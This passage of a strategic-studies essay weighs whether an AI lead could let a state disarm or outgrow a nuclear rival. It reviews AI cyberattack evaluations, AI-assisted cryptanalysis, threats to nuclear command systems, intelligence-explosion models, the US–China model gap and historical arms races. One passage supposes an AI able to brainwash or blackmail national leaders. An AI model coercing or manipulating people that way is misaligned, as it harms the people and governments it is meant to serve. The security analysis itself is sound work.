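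A state could also avoid the shield. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon relays a suggestion that missile submarines could patrol Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships and underwater drones could not reach them. They would still be exposed to the satellites Pimpale describes. A government might also smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance. Drug traffickers regularly defeat border controls, and Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia.

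Fearon's only reply to the idea that AI could detect every such attempt is "That would really be something." This isn't much of an argument, but he is right that the AI's owner would have to close every route, because the rival would need only one. The larger problem is that some of these routes are more dangerous than the missiles they would replace. Thieves could steal a bomb hidden in a foreign city, police could find it during a crisis, or it could explode by accident, so deterrence might survive in a form that made nuclear war more likely.

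### Hacking the command system

To keep an AI from seizing control of nuclear forces through their computers, Fearon proposes much stricter air-gapping, which means keeping computers physically disconnected from outside networks. Where radio is unavoidable, states could combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. He adds that disabling a command system would be only a temporary success unless the attacker then destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government.

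A nuclear command system is difficult to isolate completely because it has to detect attacks, connect the president with advisers and send out orders. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the United States is replacing analogue equipment with digital systems, which are faster but have new weaknesses in cyberspace, radio communications and supply chains. The commander of US nuclear forces told the Senate in 2025 that his command would also use AI to speed up human decisions.

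AI has become much better at attacking ordinary networks. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer version succeeded in six of ten and also defeated a simulated industrial control system in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. On a set of hacking tests called CyScenarioBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27 per cent of the time on average and its GPT-6 Astra 59 per cent, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

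On real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of Irregular's "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. These results don't show that a model could cross an air gap, let alone disable many nuclear weapons simultaneously.

The tests are more informative about the contractors and suppliers who build and maintain nuclear systems, because these companies' networks probably look more like the ones tested. An attacker could tamper with equipment or software before technicians bring it into an isolated system. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, spread to isolated machines through portable drives. Better hacking therefore makes air-gapping harder to maintain, but not useless.

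Encryption is the other part of Fearon's answer. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that researchers found with help from Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a version of the widely used cipher AES that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in use.

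An adversary could read the secrets of a government that relied on a broken algorithm or, if the algorithm verified signatures, send it forged orders. There is no public evidence that any nuclear command system is exposed. Some codes, such as the one-time pad, would survive any advance in mathematics. The pad is a random key as long as the message, which the sender and receiver use once and then destroy. An eavesdropper without the key learns only the message's length, because every message of that length fits the coded text equally well. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* makes the one-time pad the last layer of a defence against a superintelligent eavesdropper, and Fearon's printed tables could work the same way.

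Launch orders are short enough for such codes. The constant stream of data that warning satellites send would be harder to protect, and no code prevents jamming. Pimpale doubts that anyone could take over a warning system outright but thinks an attacker could confuse or delay it. When a missile may arrive within ten minutes, a short delay could be enough to prevent a launch on warning, though it would not affect submarines at sea.

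The attacker would also be vulnerable to hacking. Its plan would depend on thousands of connected satellites, drones and interceptors, which are harder to isolate than a missile silo. Fearon suggests that if both sides could hack each other's systems, neither would have much confidence in a complicated operation, and this might slightly favour peace.

### Before the countermeasures are ready

Most of Fearon's countermeasures take time to build. He acknowledges that delays could matter for conventional forces but says less about delays in the nuclear case. There, he expects a threatened state to respond at a speed that depends on its politics and organisation.

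In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) describe a worrying scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The United States is planning twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines, which it expects to use for decades. Before the last one made its first patrol, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected the submarine to face when it retired.

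An attacker also needs time to turn an invention into working forces. Suppose it takes *a* years to build them, the defender notices after *d* years, and a response takes another *b* years. The defender is vulnerable for *d* + *b* − *a* years, if that number is positive. For example, if a satellite network takes six years to build, a defender who notices after two years and needs three more to respond is ready a year before the network is finished. If AI cuts the building time to three years and nothing else changes, the defender is vulnerable for two years.

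In the meantime, the trailing state could send more submarines to sea and disperse its launchers. Pimpale agrees that building more weapons would work in the short term, but thinks a state with worse AI would eventually pay more for each new silo than its rival would pay to defeat that silo. He assumes the trailing state's costs stay the same, which is unlikely if it is only a year or two behind in AI.

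A rival may get much less warning of new software than of new satellites. A state that found a weakness in its rival's encryption and kept it secret might have months or years to exploit it. The state could learn a great deal about its rival's forces in that time, but it would still have to destroy them.

Fearon's reply is weakest against capabilities that nobody has imagined yet. He compares speculation about them to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. If AI can do anything that physics allows, he argues, no policy offers protection, and it makes little sense to race for powers that people couldn't trust even their own government with. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he doubts nuclear weapons would then be the leaders' most urgent problem.

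This is a sensible rule for planning, but being unable to imagine a weapon is poor evidence that it can't exist. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction the next day. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

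Nobody can calculate the probability that AI would give a state a disarming advantage, but for some leaders even a small probability is enough reason to race. In the earlier example, where losing a decisive race carried a penalty of 1,000, a chance of just over 4 per cent was enough to make a government race. Persuading a government that a disarming advantage is unlikely therefore might not stop it from racing.

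### Small gains in first-strike ability

AI could make nuclear war more likely without making a disarming strike reliable. Fearon accepts that AI might reduce the damage an attacker should expect from retaliation. He doubts this would lead to a planned attack in peacetime and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

Suppose a state would lose 100 if it were struck first, and 80 if it struck first, because the rival would still retaliate. If it loses nothing by waiting unless the rival attacks, striking first is better only when the chance of an attack is above 80 per cent. Now suppose AI lets the state destroy more of its rival's weapons, which reduces the loss from striking first to 50. That loss is still so terrible that no sensible leader would choose it in peacetime, but in a crisis the state would do better to strike first if it thought an attack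 was more than 50 per cent likely. The rival knows this, so it has more reason to expect an attack and to strike first itself.

Leaders may reason this way even if the technical gain is imaginary. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. Geist thinks AI could have a huge effect on stability even if retaliatory forces remain safe.

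The same fear can drive an arms race long before anyone has the capability. A government that doubts its deterrent will survive may build more missiles, prepare to launch on warning or let machines make part of the launch decision, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system. Its rival then faces a larger arsenal that could be launched with less time for human judgement. Fearon advises making retaliatory forces harder to destroy. Submarines and decoys would do this and give leaders time to check whether an attack is real, whereas launching on warning would leave them only minutes to decide.

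## Could a lead in AI become permanent?

A state that could never safely disarm a nuclear rival might still outgrow it so much that the rival's science and industry hardly mattered. This would probably take years, and the lead would have to survive everything the rival did to catch up. Even then, the rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons would limit what the leading state could do with its wealth.

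### How a six-month lead grows

AI companies already use AI to write code for new AI systems and to run experiments on them. If AI did all of this research, each system could build a better successor, which would do better research. Rendall and colleagues describe similar feedback in hardware, where AI could improve chips and help factories make more of them. Success also attracts investment, which pays for more chips and research.

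Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that these kinds of feedback would distribute power differently. An explosion in software would tend to concentrate power in one company or country, because better software needs no new factories. If software alone stalled, better chips and more chip factories could still speed up progress. This speedup would start more gradually and spread the gains across many countries and industries. Rivals would also have more time, since a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, according to figures Sytsma collects in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND, 2026).

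The same head start gives a larger advantage when AI improves faster. With a six-month lead, a state's AI is about 3 times (the square root of 10) as capable as its rival's if capability grows tenfold a year, and about 32 times as capable if it grows a thousandfold.

| Lag | Capability grows tenfold a year | Capability grows a thousandfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| **2 months** | 1.5 times | 3.2 times |
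| **3 months** | 1.8 times | 5.6 times |
| **6 months** | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| **8 months** | 4.6 times | 100 times |
| **12 months** | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Capability here means something like effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were extra chips. A 32-fold advantage in effective computing power would not make an army 32 times as strong.

Sytsma cites an estimate by Eth and Davidson (2025) that better software currently doubles effective computing power about every six months. Automating AI research might shorten that to one or two months. A six-month lead would then give the leader 8 to 64 times as much effective computing power as its rival, compared with twice as much today.

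### Whether the feedback would accelerate or fizzle

Many models of this process use the equation

rate of improvement = *kA*ʳ

where *A* is the capability of AI, *k* is a constant and *r* measures how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress, and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, returns diminish. If it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating until the equation reaches infinity on a definite date, although Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally.

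In the next table, two states follow this equation. One starts six months after the other, and neither copies anything. Progress begins at tenfold a year.

| *r* | Leader's advantage when the second state starts | Leader's advantage later |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 2.5 times | 1.2 times after four and a half years |
| **1** | 3.2 times | 3.2 times at any later date |
| **1.5** | 5.6 times | 27 times after three months |

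If returns diminish, then, a lead fades even without theft or imitation.

The philosopher David Thorstad's objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) are in effect arguments for a low *r*. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks hold research back, and that enormous increases in computing power have produced only steady gains at tasks such as chess. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) places him among critics who think that predictions of an intelligence explosion often rely on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

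Chess is weaker evidence than it looks. Ord points out that chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, so a steady gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Neither ratings nor odds of winning measure how good a system would be at AI research, which the feedback depends on. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because an AI that writes code instantly still has to wait for a training run to finish.

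Ord's own analysis centres on that wait, the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, which he calls the "generation time". He proves that capability can shoot up towards infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and endless further doublings fit into the six months after that. But if no doubling could take less than a month, growth would level off at about 4,000-fold a year, and a six-month lead would never give more than a 64-fold advantage.

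Ord thinks a floor of some kind is very likely. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up as AI replaces human researchers, settle at a fast but steady rate, and finally flatten out near a ceiling. For a state six months behind, the gap would widen during the acceleration and stay wide during the steady growth. It would close when the follower reached the ceiling, six months after the leader.

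Such a lead would be temporary, but it might be very large for months or years. This is more reassuring to a government that fears its rival will outgrow it than to one that fears its rival will disarm it. Ord himself warns that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

The two states might also face different limits on what their AI can do. If even the best possible AI does more with more computing power, the state with more chips stays ahead. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's capacity in large clusters of AI chips and China had 15 per cent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. But that advantage comes from owning more chips, not from reaching a given level of AI first, and China might reverse it. *America is Running the Wrong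 AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) notes that China recently added about 600 terawatt-hours of electricity demand in one year, compared with about 130 in the United States, and argues that China could build data centres at a speed the West would struggle to match.

### When economic growth does the work

Sytsma modeled when a brief lead in AGI would turn into lasting economic dominance. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in AI quality, AI use, and hardware. Wider use improves the AI through experience, and the extra income buys more hardware. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, which then fades. In about half of 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower after 20 years.

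That result depends heavily on the rate at which a gap in AI quality widens or closes by itself. Sytsma sampled this rate uniformly between −0.3 and 0.5 a year, so the gap was set to widen by itself in roughly five-eighths of the runs. About 78 per cent of those runs ended in a 100-fold difference in income, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest. The length of the head start mattered much less. When investment adjusted quickly, extending the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs with a 100-fold difference from 46 to 62 per cent.

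For the top of the range, Sytsma assumes that a quarter of the leader's faster software progress survives imitation by the follower. If only a twentieth survived, the same formula would give about 0.1. That is less than 0.15 a year, the rate at which economists commonly assume research knowledge goes out of date, so the gap would tend to close. The economic case for a permanent lead therefore depends on how well rivals can copy the leader, which nobody has measured for AI that does its own research.

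Even when the gap widened by itself, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich as the follower. The follower would have time to react, but in the model it has to react early. Once the leader was five times as rich, a strong campaign to restrict its chips, supply chains and learning prevented the 100-fold gap in only about 12 per cent of these runs, compared with 93 per cent of the runs where the gap did not widen by itself. It is hard to see how China could mount such a campaign today, because the United States controls access to the best chips.

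### How rivals catch up

The most direct way to catch up is to steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a finished AI system. With capability growing a thousandfold a year, a spy agency that always obtained the newest weights within two months would cut a 32-fold gap to about threefold. A single theft might be enough if the stolen AI could do AI research, since the thief could then use it to build better AI, as the leader does. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The thief would still need chips to run the stolen AI. With a fifth of the leader's computing power, it could run only a fifth as many copies.

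A company can also train its own model on a rival model's answers, a method called distillation, which requires only a customer's access. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator thezvi describes Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, as "somewhat distilled".

Distillation transfers only what the leader's model will show to customers, and American companies build in safeguards against requests for hacking help. Later that month, the British and American governments jointly tested K3's hacking ability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76 per cent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible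 explanation. If that is right, imitation helps least with the abilities that most worry a government afraid of being disarmed. However, the test was preliminary and used a small set of benchmarks.

Published research and open-weight releases, in which a company lets anyone download its model's weights, spread progress further. Moonshot launched K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and released the weights twelve days later, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Such releases bring third countries within months of the leaders. They also help the United States, whose companies can study and run the same models.

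All these ways of copying except theft depend on what the leader chooses to share. A company that expected a decisive lead could stop publishing, keep its best model for its own researchers and sell a weaker one. Its rivals would then have to steal the model or make the same discoveries themselves.

### The gap between American and Chinese models in late 2026

The newest measurement, dated 3 December 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind, so the comparison is between open and closed models as much as between countries.

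Counting days in this way can understate how far behind the follower is, because the count stops when the follower matches an old score, however far the leader has moved on since. EconoTimes puts K3.1 Pro at about 46 or 47 points on the Intelligence Index, a separate measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which is 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each side's results and compare the two lines, but acknowledges that this can hide a sudden change of pace.

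The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates trends of this kind. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) combines results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, using a statistical method that puts different tests on one scale by estimating task difficulty and model capability together. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models and about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own report had put it close to much newer American models. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI also found that the gap was widening.

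Two and a half months later, Kimi K3 made that estimate look out of date. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the American lead might have collapsed, but the size of the gap depended on the test. K3 came first in a ranking of code for the visible parts of websites. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that it solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark on which some American models scored close to 90 per cent. Overall, thezvi put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

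These estimates range from about three to eight months, and they share some weaknesses. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of benchmarks for all models, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once the leaders have nearly perfect scores on an old test, followers can seem to catch up while the leaders move on to harder work. Models may also do better on tests than in practice, as thezvi suspects of K3. Most importantly, the comparisons cover only public models, and a company's unreleased models would matter more in a race to automate research.

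A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in capability. If the lag falls from eight months to four while capability growth speeds up from tenfold to a hundredfold a year, the leader is still 4.6 times as capable as the follower. thezvi makes this point about K3, accepting that it is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but adding that "the months are denser now".

Anthropic predicted in a pitch deck, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence against that prediction so far. But people were still doing part of the research in those years, so the measured lags are weak evidence about what would happen once AI did all of it.

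### Why the best AI may not bring the most power

A state also has to turn better AI into wealth or military strength. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. It describes five mechanisms by which the United States or China could gain or lose power as AGI develops. One way to lose power is to reach AGI first and then handle it badly, which fits RAND's argument about careful adopters.

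Klaassen and McDonald argue that adoption matters more than invention. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* for the view that using a technology widely usually brings more benefit than chasing ever-smaller improvements. They think a model close to the best can greatly raise productivity in factories, hospitals and banks. In their view, China may be years ahead in adoption. It has more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and 72 per cent of its people say they trust AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States.

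Their evidence is suggestive at best. Industrial robots don't necessarily use advanced AI, and they give no Chinese figure to compare with their claim that only 40 per cent of American and European firms have built AI into their work.

The argument itself is stronger, at least while people still do much of the work. Imagine a country where superb AI does a fifth of all work instantly and the rest takes as long as before. All the work then takes 80 per cent of the time it used to, so output rises by 25 per cent. In a second country, mediocre AI halves the time needed for three-fifths of the work. The total time falls to 70 per cent, and output rises by 43 per cent. No improvement in the first country's AI could close that gap unless the country also used it more widely.

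Sytsma's main model removes this bottleneck by assuming that AGI works reliably and can replace people in every task. He finds that dropping the assumption of perfect replacement would not necessarily prevent economic dominance but would probably change when and how it came about. A country would still need time to build robots, rewrite regulations and persuade people to trust the technology, and its rivals could use that time to catch up.

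Slow adoption offers much less protection against a lead in AI research or weapons. To speed up AI research or improve military hacking, a government would have to change how a few organizations work, rather than how millions of firms do. Slow adoption therefore gives a trailing state a good reason to doubt that its rival will quickly outgrow it, but only a weak reason to doubt that its rival could surprise it with a dangerous new capability.

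### Evidence for and against a lasting lead

The clearest sign that a lead could last would be a generation time that kept falling without a matching rise in computing power. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times. Accelerating growth alone would not show that an explosion was under way. Ord shows that capability could grow by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after, and so on indefinitely, without ever becoming infinite.

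If Chinese companies took much longer than three to eight months to match models that American companies had kept to themselves, that would also be evidence for a lasting lead. Sytsma would also look for signs of economic feedback, such as whether wider use is improving a country's AI and how much of the proceeds the country spends on hardware.

If AI contributed far more research each year and progress still didn't speed up, Thorstad's doubts would look right. A rival that matched a secret model within weeks would show that theft or independent discovery can let others keep up even with a leader that shares nothing. A fall in the measured lag would count against a permanent lead only if the lag shrank by a larger factor than progress sped up, as in the example of the eight-month and four-month lags.

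American chip restrictions may soon provide a partial test of whether a lead in AI could become permanent. According to EconoTimes, they could stretch Moonshot's release gap from six months to twelve or longer. If Chinese models fall further behind for that reason, it would mainly show the value of controlling the supply of chips, though believers in a decisive lead will probably take it as confirmation. The advantage from controlling supply could disappear once China made enough good chips of its own.

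## Past races for weapons thought to be decisive

No state has yet had a large enough lead in AI to show whether it would be decisive. But governments have held similar beliefs about other weapons and war plans, and in four cases historians can compare those beliefs with what happened. The first case, the war plans of 1914, is about the advantage of striking first. The other three are about leads in technology: the American atomic monopoly, the hydrogen bomb and the American missile shield of the 1980s.

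### The war plans of 1914

Before the First World War, European generals taught that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) collects their arguments, some of them very weak. The French general Ferdinand Foch thought he could prove mathematically that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. At ten shots a minute each, they fire 10,000 more. Foch ignored the fact that defenders could shelter in trenches while attackers crossed open ground.

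Leaders who believed in the offensive thought that even a day's delay in mobilising (calling up reserves and moving them to the front) could be disastrous. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day of delay. French and Russian officials feared that Germany would mobilise in secret, and the Russians hoped to do the same. Mobilising in secret was possible but gave little advantage. Van Evera estimates that governments detected most secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond in a day or two, so the largest possible head start was about two to four days.

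Russia began secret preparations on 25 July 1914 and ordered full mobilisation on 30 July. Germany's plan required a surprise attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège, so German mobilisation meant war. Fear of moving second played a part, but Van Evera himself concludes only that the war was pre-emptive "in some modest measure".

German leaders also feared Russia's growing strength. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent over four years. In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, told the head of the foreign office that Germany was still a match for its enemies but would not be in two or three years. This was a commitment problem, since Russia could not bind itself to leave a weaker Germany alone. Van Evera partly blames the cult of the offensive for this fear too, because a bigger Russian army would have been much less frightening if German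 leaders had believed they could hold it off from trenches.

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, rejects much of this account. He argues that German leaders wanted to dominate the continent and expected a long and bloody war, and that fear of their enemies moving first was not why they attacked. There is good evidence that some of them expected a long war. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a debate about the war's origins, Marc Trachtenberg reports that Moltke predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would exhaust Germany even if Germany won. Some General Staff studies concluded that the army could not surround and destroy the French army, which was the war plan's basic aim.

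Despite his doubts, Moltke wanted war, "the sooner the better", because he was comparing a war in 1914 with a worse war later, not with peace. Suppose a government values victory at 100, lasting peace at 60 and defeat at zero. It thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of winning now and a 30 per cent chance in three years. It does better to fight now if it puts the chance of a later war above one in three. If it lowers its estimates of winning to 40 and 20 per cent, it does better to fight now only if it puts the chance of a later war above one in two. Greater pessimism would therefore restrain some governments, but not Moltke, who thought war was unavoidable.

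Historians disagree about whether Germany was unusual in thinking this way. Trachtenberg finds similar talk in Paris, where General Edouard de Castelnau, the army's second-highest officer, wrote during the crisis that France would never find a better occasion strategically. In *Better Now Than Later*, Snyder (2014) treats the fact that every continental great power saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war as a paradox. If time was on Russia's side, its ally France should have preferred to wait. Trachtenberg suggests that France might have had a political reason not to wait, since it could be sure of Russian help in a war over Serbia but perhaps not in one over something else.

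In the same debate, Dale Copeland replies that France and Russia would have preferred peace or a negotiated settlement, and that they mobilised only because they thought war was days away. Stephen Schuker adds that Germany had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Robert Jervis, who introduces the debate, doesn't find the German fears unreasonable.

Germany's civilian leaders also misread their rivals, and until 29 July they thought Russia was bluffing. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg then learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation, and at three the next morning he told Austria to accept a negotiated solution. This counts against the view that all of Germany's leaders were set on a continental war. But Russia ordered full mobilisation that evening, and his change of mind came too late to matter.

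### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Japan surrendered within days of the second atomic attack, but it had already lost most of its navy, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it. The United States gained much less from its monopoly in dealing with the Soviet Union.

Herbert York, a physicist and former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that many Americans thought the US monopoly on the atomic bomb made up for the larger armies of the communist countries. During the monopoly, communists took power in Czechoslovakia and captured Peking, and the Soviet Union blockaded the land routes to Berlin. The bomb may have discouraged something worse, since Soviet forces never tried to shoot down the aircraft supplying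 the city. But the Soviet Union kept up the blockade for almost a year, and lifted it only after the airlift had shown that Berlin could be supplied by air.

To make the monopoly last, the United States would have had to stop the Soviet bomb programme. President Harry Truman's government never tried to do this by force, for good practical reasons. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and it knew little about where the Soviet nuclear sites were. The Soviet army could also have responded by invading western Europe. In May 1949 a panel of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor do much to stop such an invasion.

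The United States also had political reasons not to attack. The Soviet Union had been an ally until 1945, and an unprovoked attack would have horrified much of the American public. Truman's government instead proposed international control of atomic energy, a plan that the physicists J. Robert Oppenheimer and Isidor Rabi had in effect originated. The Soviet Union rejected it.

Most officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Most American atomic scientists had made a much better estimate at the end of the war, when they predicted that the Soviet Union would need four or five years. The Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. According to York, many officials had forgotten the scientists' estimate or never heard it, and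 a Soviet bomb did not fit their picture of the Soviet Union as a backward country.

Espionage helped the Soviet programme. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a summary of Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, an official who joined the Soviet atomic intelligence department after the war found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them secret American documents. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, used American material to check his own team's results.

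The monopoly is therefore evidence against two of the claims about a decisive lead, that it would last and that its holder could use it to control a rival. It is weaker evidence about a lead held by a government willing to do what Truman would not, especially one with hundreds of bombs and a good map of its targets. The false belief that the monopoly would last also did some damage. Because so many Americans had counted on the monopoly lasting, they saw the Soviet test as a challenge they had to answer.

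### The hydrogen bomb

The physicist Edward Teller and his allies in government wanted to respond with a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. This weapon uses an ordinary atomic bomb to set off fusion in light atoms, and its builders can make it almost as powerful as they like by adding cheap fuel. Supporters said that forgoing it would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender.

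The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists under Oppenheimer who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed the crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. None of the eight members present supported it. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and that one bomb could devastate hundreds of square miles, but they doubted that a Soviet lead would matter. The majority wrote that if the Soviet Union used such a weapon, American retaliation with existing atomic bombs would be "comparably effective".

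This kind of doubt helped most in the earlier calculations. The committee recommended making more nuclear material, developing atomic bombs for use on the battlefield, and continuing work on "boosters", which use a little fusion fuel to make an ordinary atomic bomb more efficient. It was therefore not relying on Soviet goodwill alone, because a country that did all this could safely come second.

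The committee's majority also feared that the hydrogen bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and thought the United States should never build it. It is hard to know whether they would have reached the same conclusion if their only argument had been the strategic one, that a Soviet lead would not matter.

Rabi and Enrico Fermi, the two members in the minority, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the pledge might be useful even without inspectors, because nobody could be confident in a design without testing it, and other countries would probably detect the test. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, neither government ever raised an alternative with the other, and the two may have missed a great opportunity for arms control.

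Truman approved the programme in January 1950. Officials at the final meeting recalled that he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when his advisers said yes, replied that the United States had no choice. If that is how he decided, the committee's main argument played no part. The committee had accepted that Moscow might build the bomb, but had considered how much Moscow would gain from it and explained why the United States could still hold back.

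The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, which was about 1,000 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller bomb, which got part of its energy from fusion, in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. For three years the United States had the lead that Teller's side had feared the Soviet Union would gain, but it neither disarmed the Soviet Union nor came to dominate it. This is evidence against the idea that the lead was decisive in itself, but weaker evidence about what Stalin would have done with one.

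York later tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and tested its smaller bomb in August 1953, as it did, while the United States improved its atomic bombs faster. In the case he considered most probable, the first full Soviet hydrogen bomb would have come in 1957 or 1958, well after the first American one. In the worst plausible case, it would have come in November 1955, as it actually did. The Soviet Union could then have been briefly ahead, but the United States would have had a large and improved stock of atomic bombs. Scientific American, which published York's article, summarized him as finding the committee "basically correct".

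York expected a delay partly because, without an American test in 1952, Soviet scientists would have had no fallout to analyse for clues to the design. Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, later said that his side had learned nothing useful from the fallout, which weakens this part of York's argument. York also thought that the American test gave the Soviet Union a reason to hurry, which is still plausible. His worst case depends on whether atomic bombs would have deterred a Soviet Union with a few hydrogen bombs, not on a Soviet delay. They probably would have, because a bomber carrying an atomic bomb could still destroy much of Moscow.

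The sceptics were probably right, but this did not affect the decision. They were advisers, and the man who decided did not share their doubt and may not have even considered it.

### The American missile shield

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme on weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly known as Star Wars. Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to stop them from retaliating after an American first strike. Even an imperfect shield could have prevented retaliation, because it would have faced only the missiles that survived the strike.

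Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out that most writing about SDI relies on American sources. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, instead used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. He found that Soviet experts were sceptical early on, but their scepticism had little effect at first. Soon after Reagan's speech, a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototype laser or particle-beam weapons were unlikely to be in place before about 2000. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership nevertheless approved two enormous research programmes to match SDI.

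The arms industry had proposed the projects, many of which were old ones that it bundled together to secure funding. According to Podvig, leaders who worried that missile defences would be destabilising had no alternative to offer to the industry's plan.

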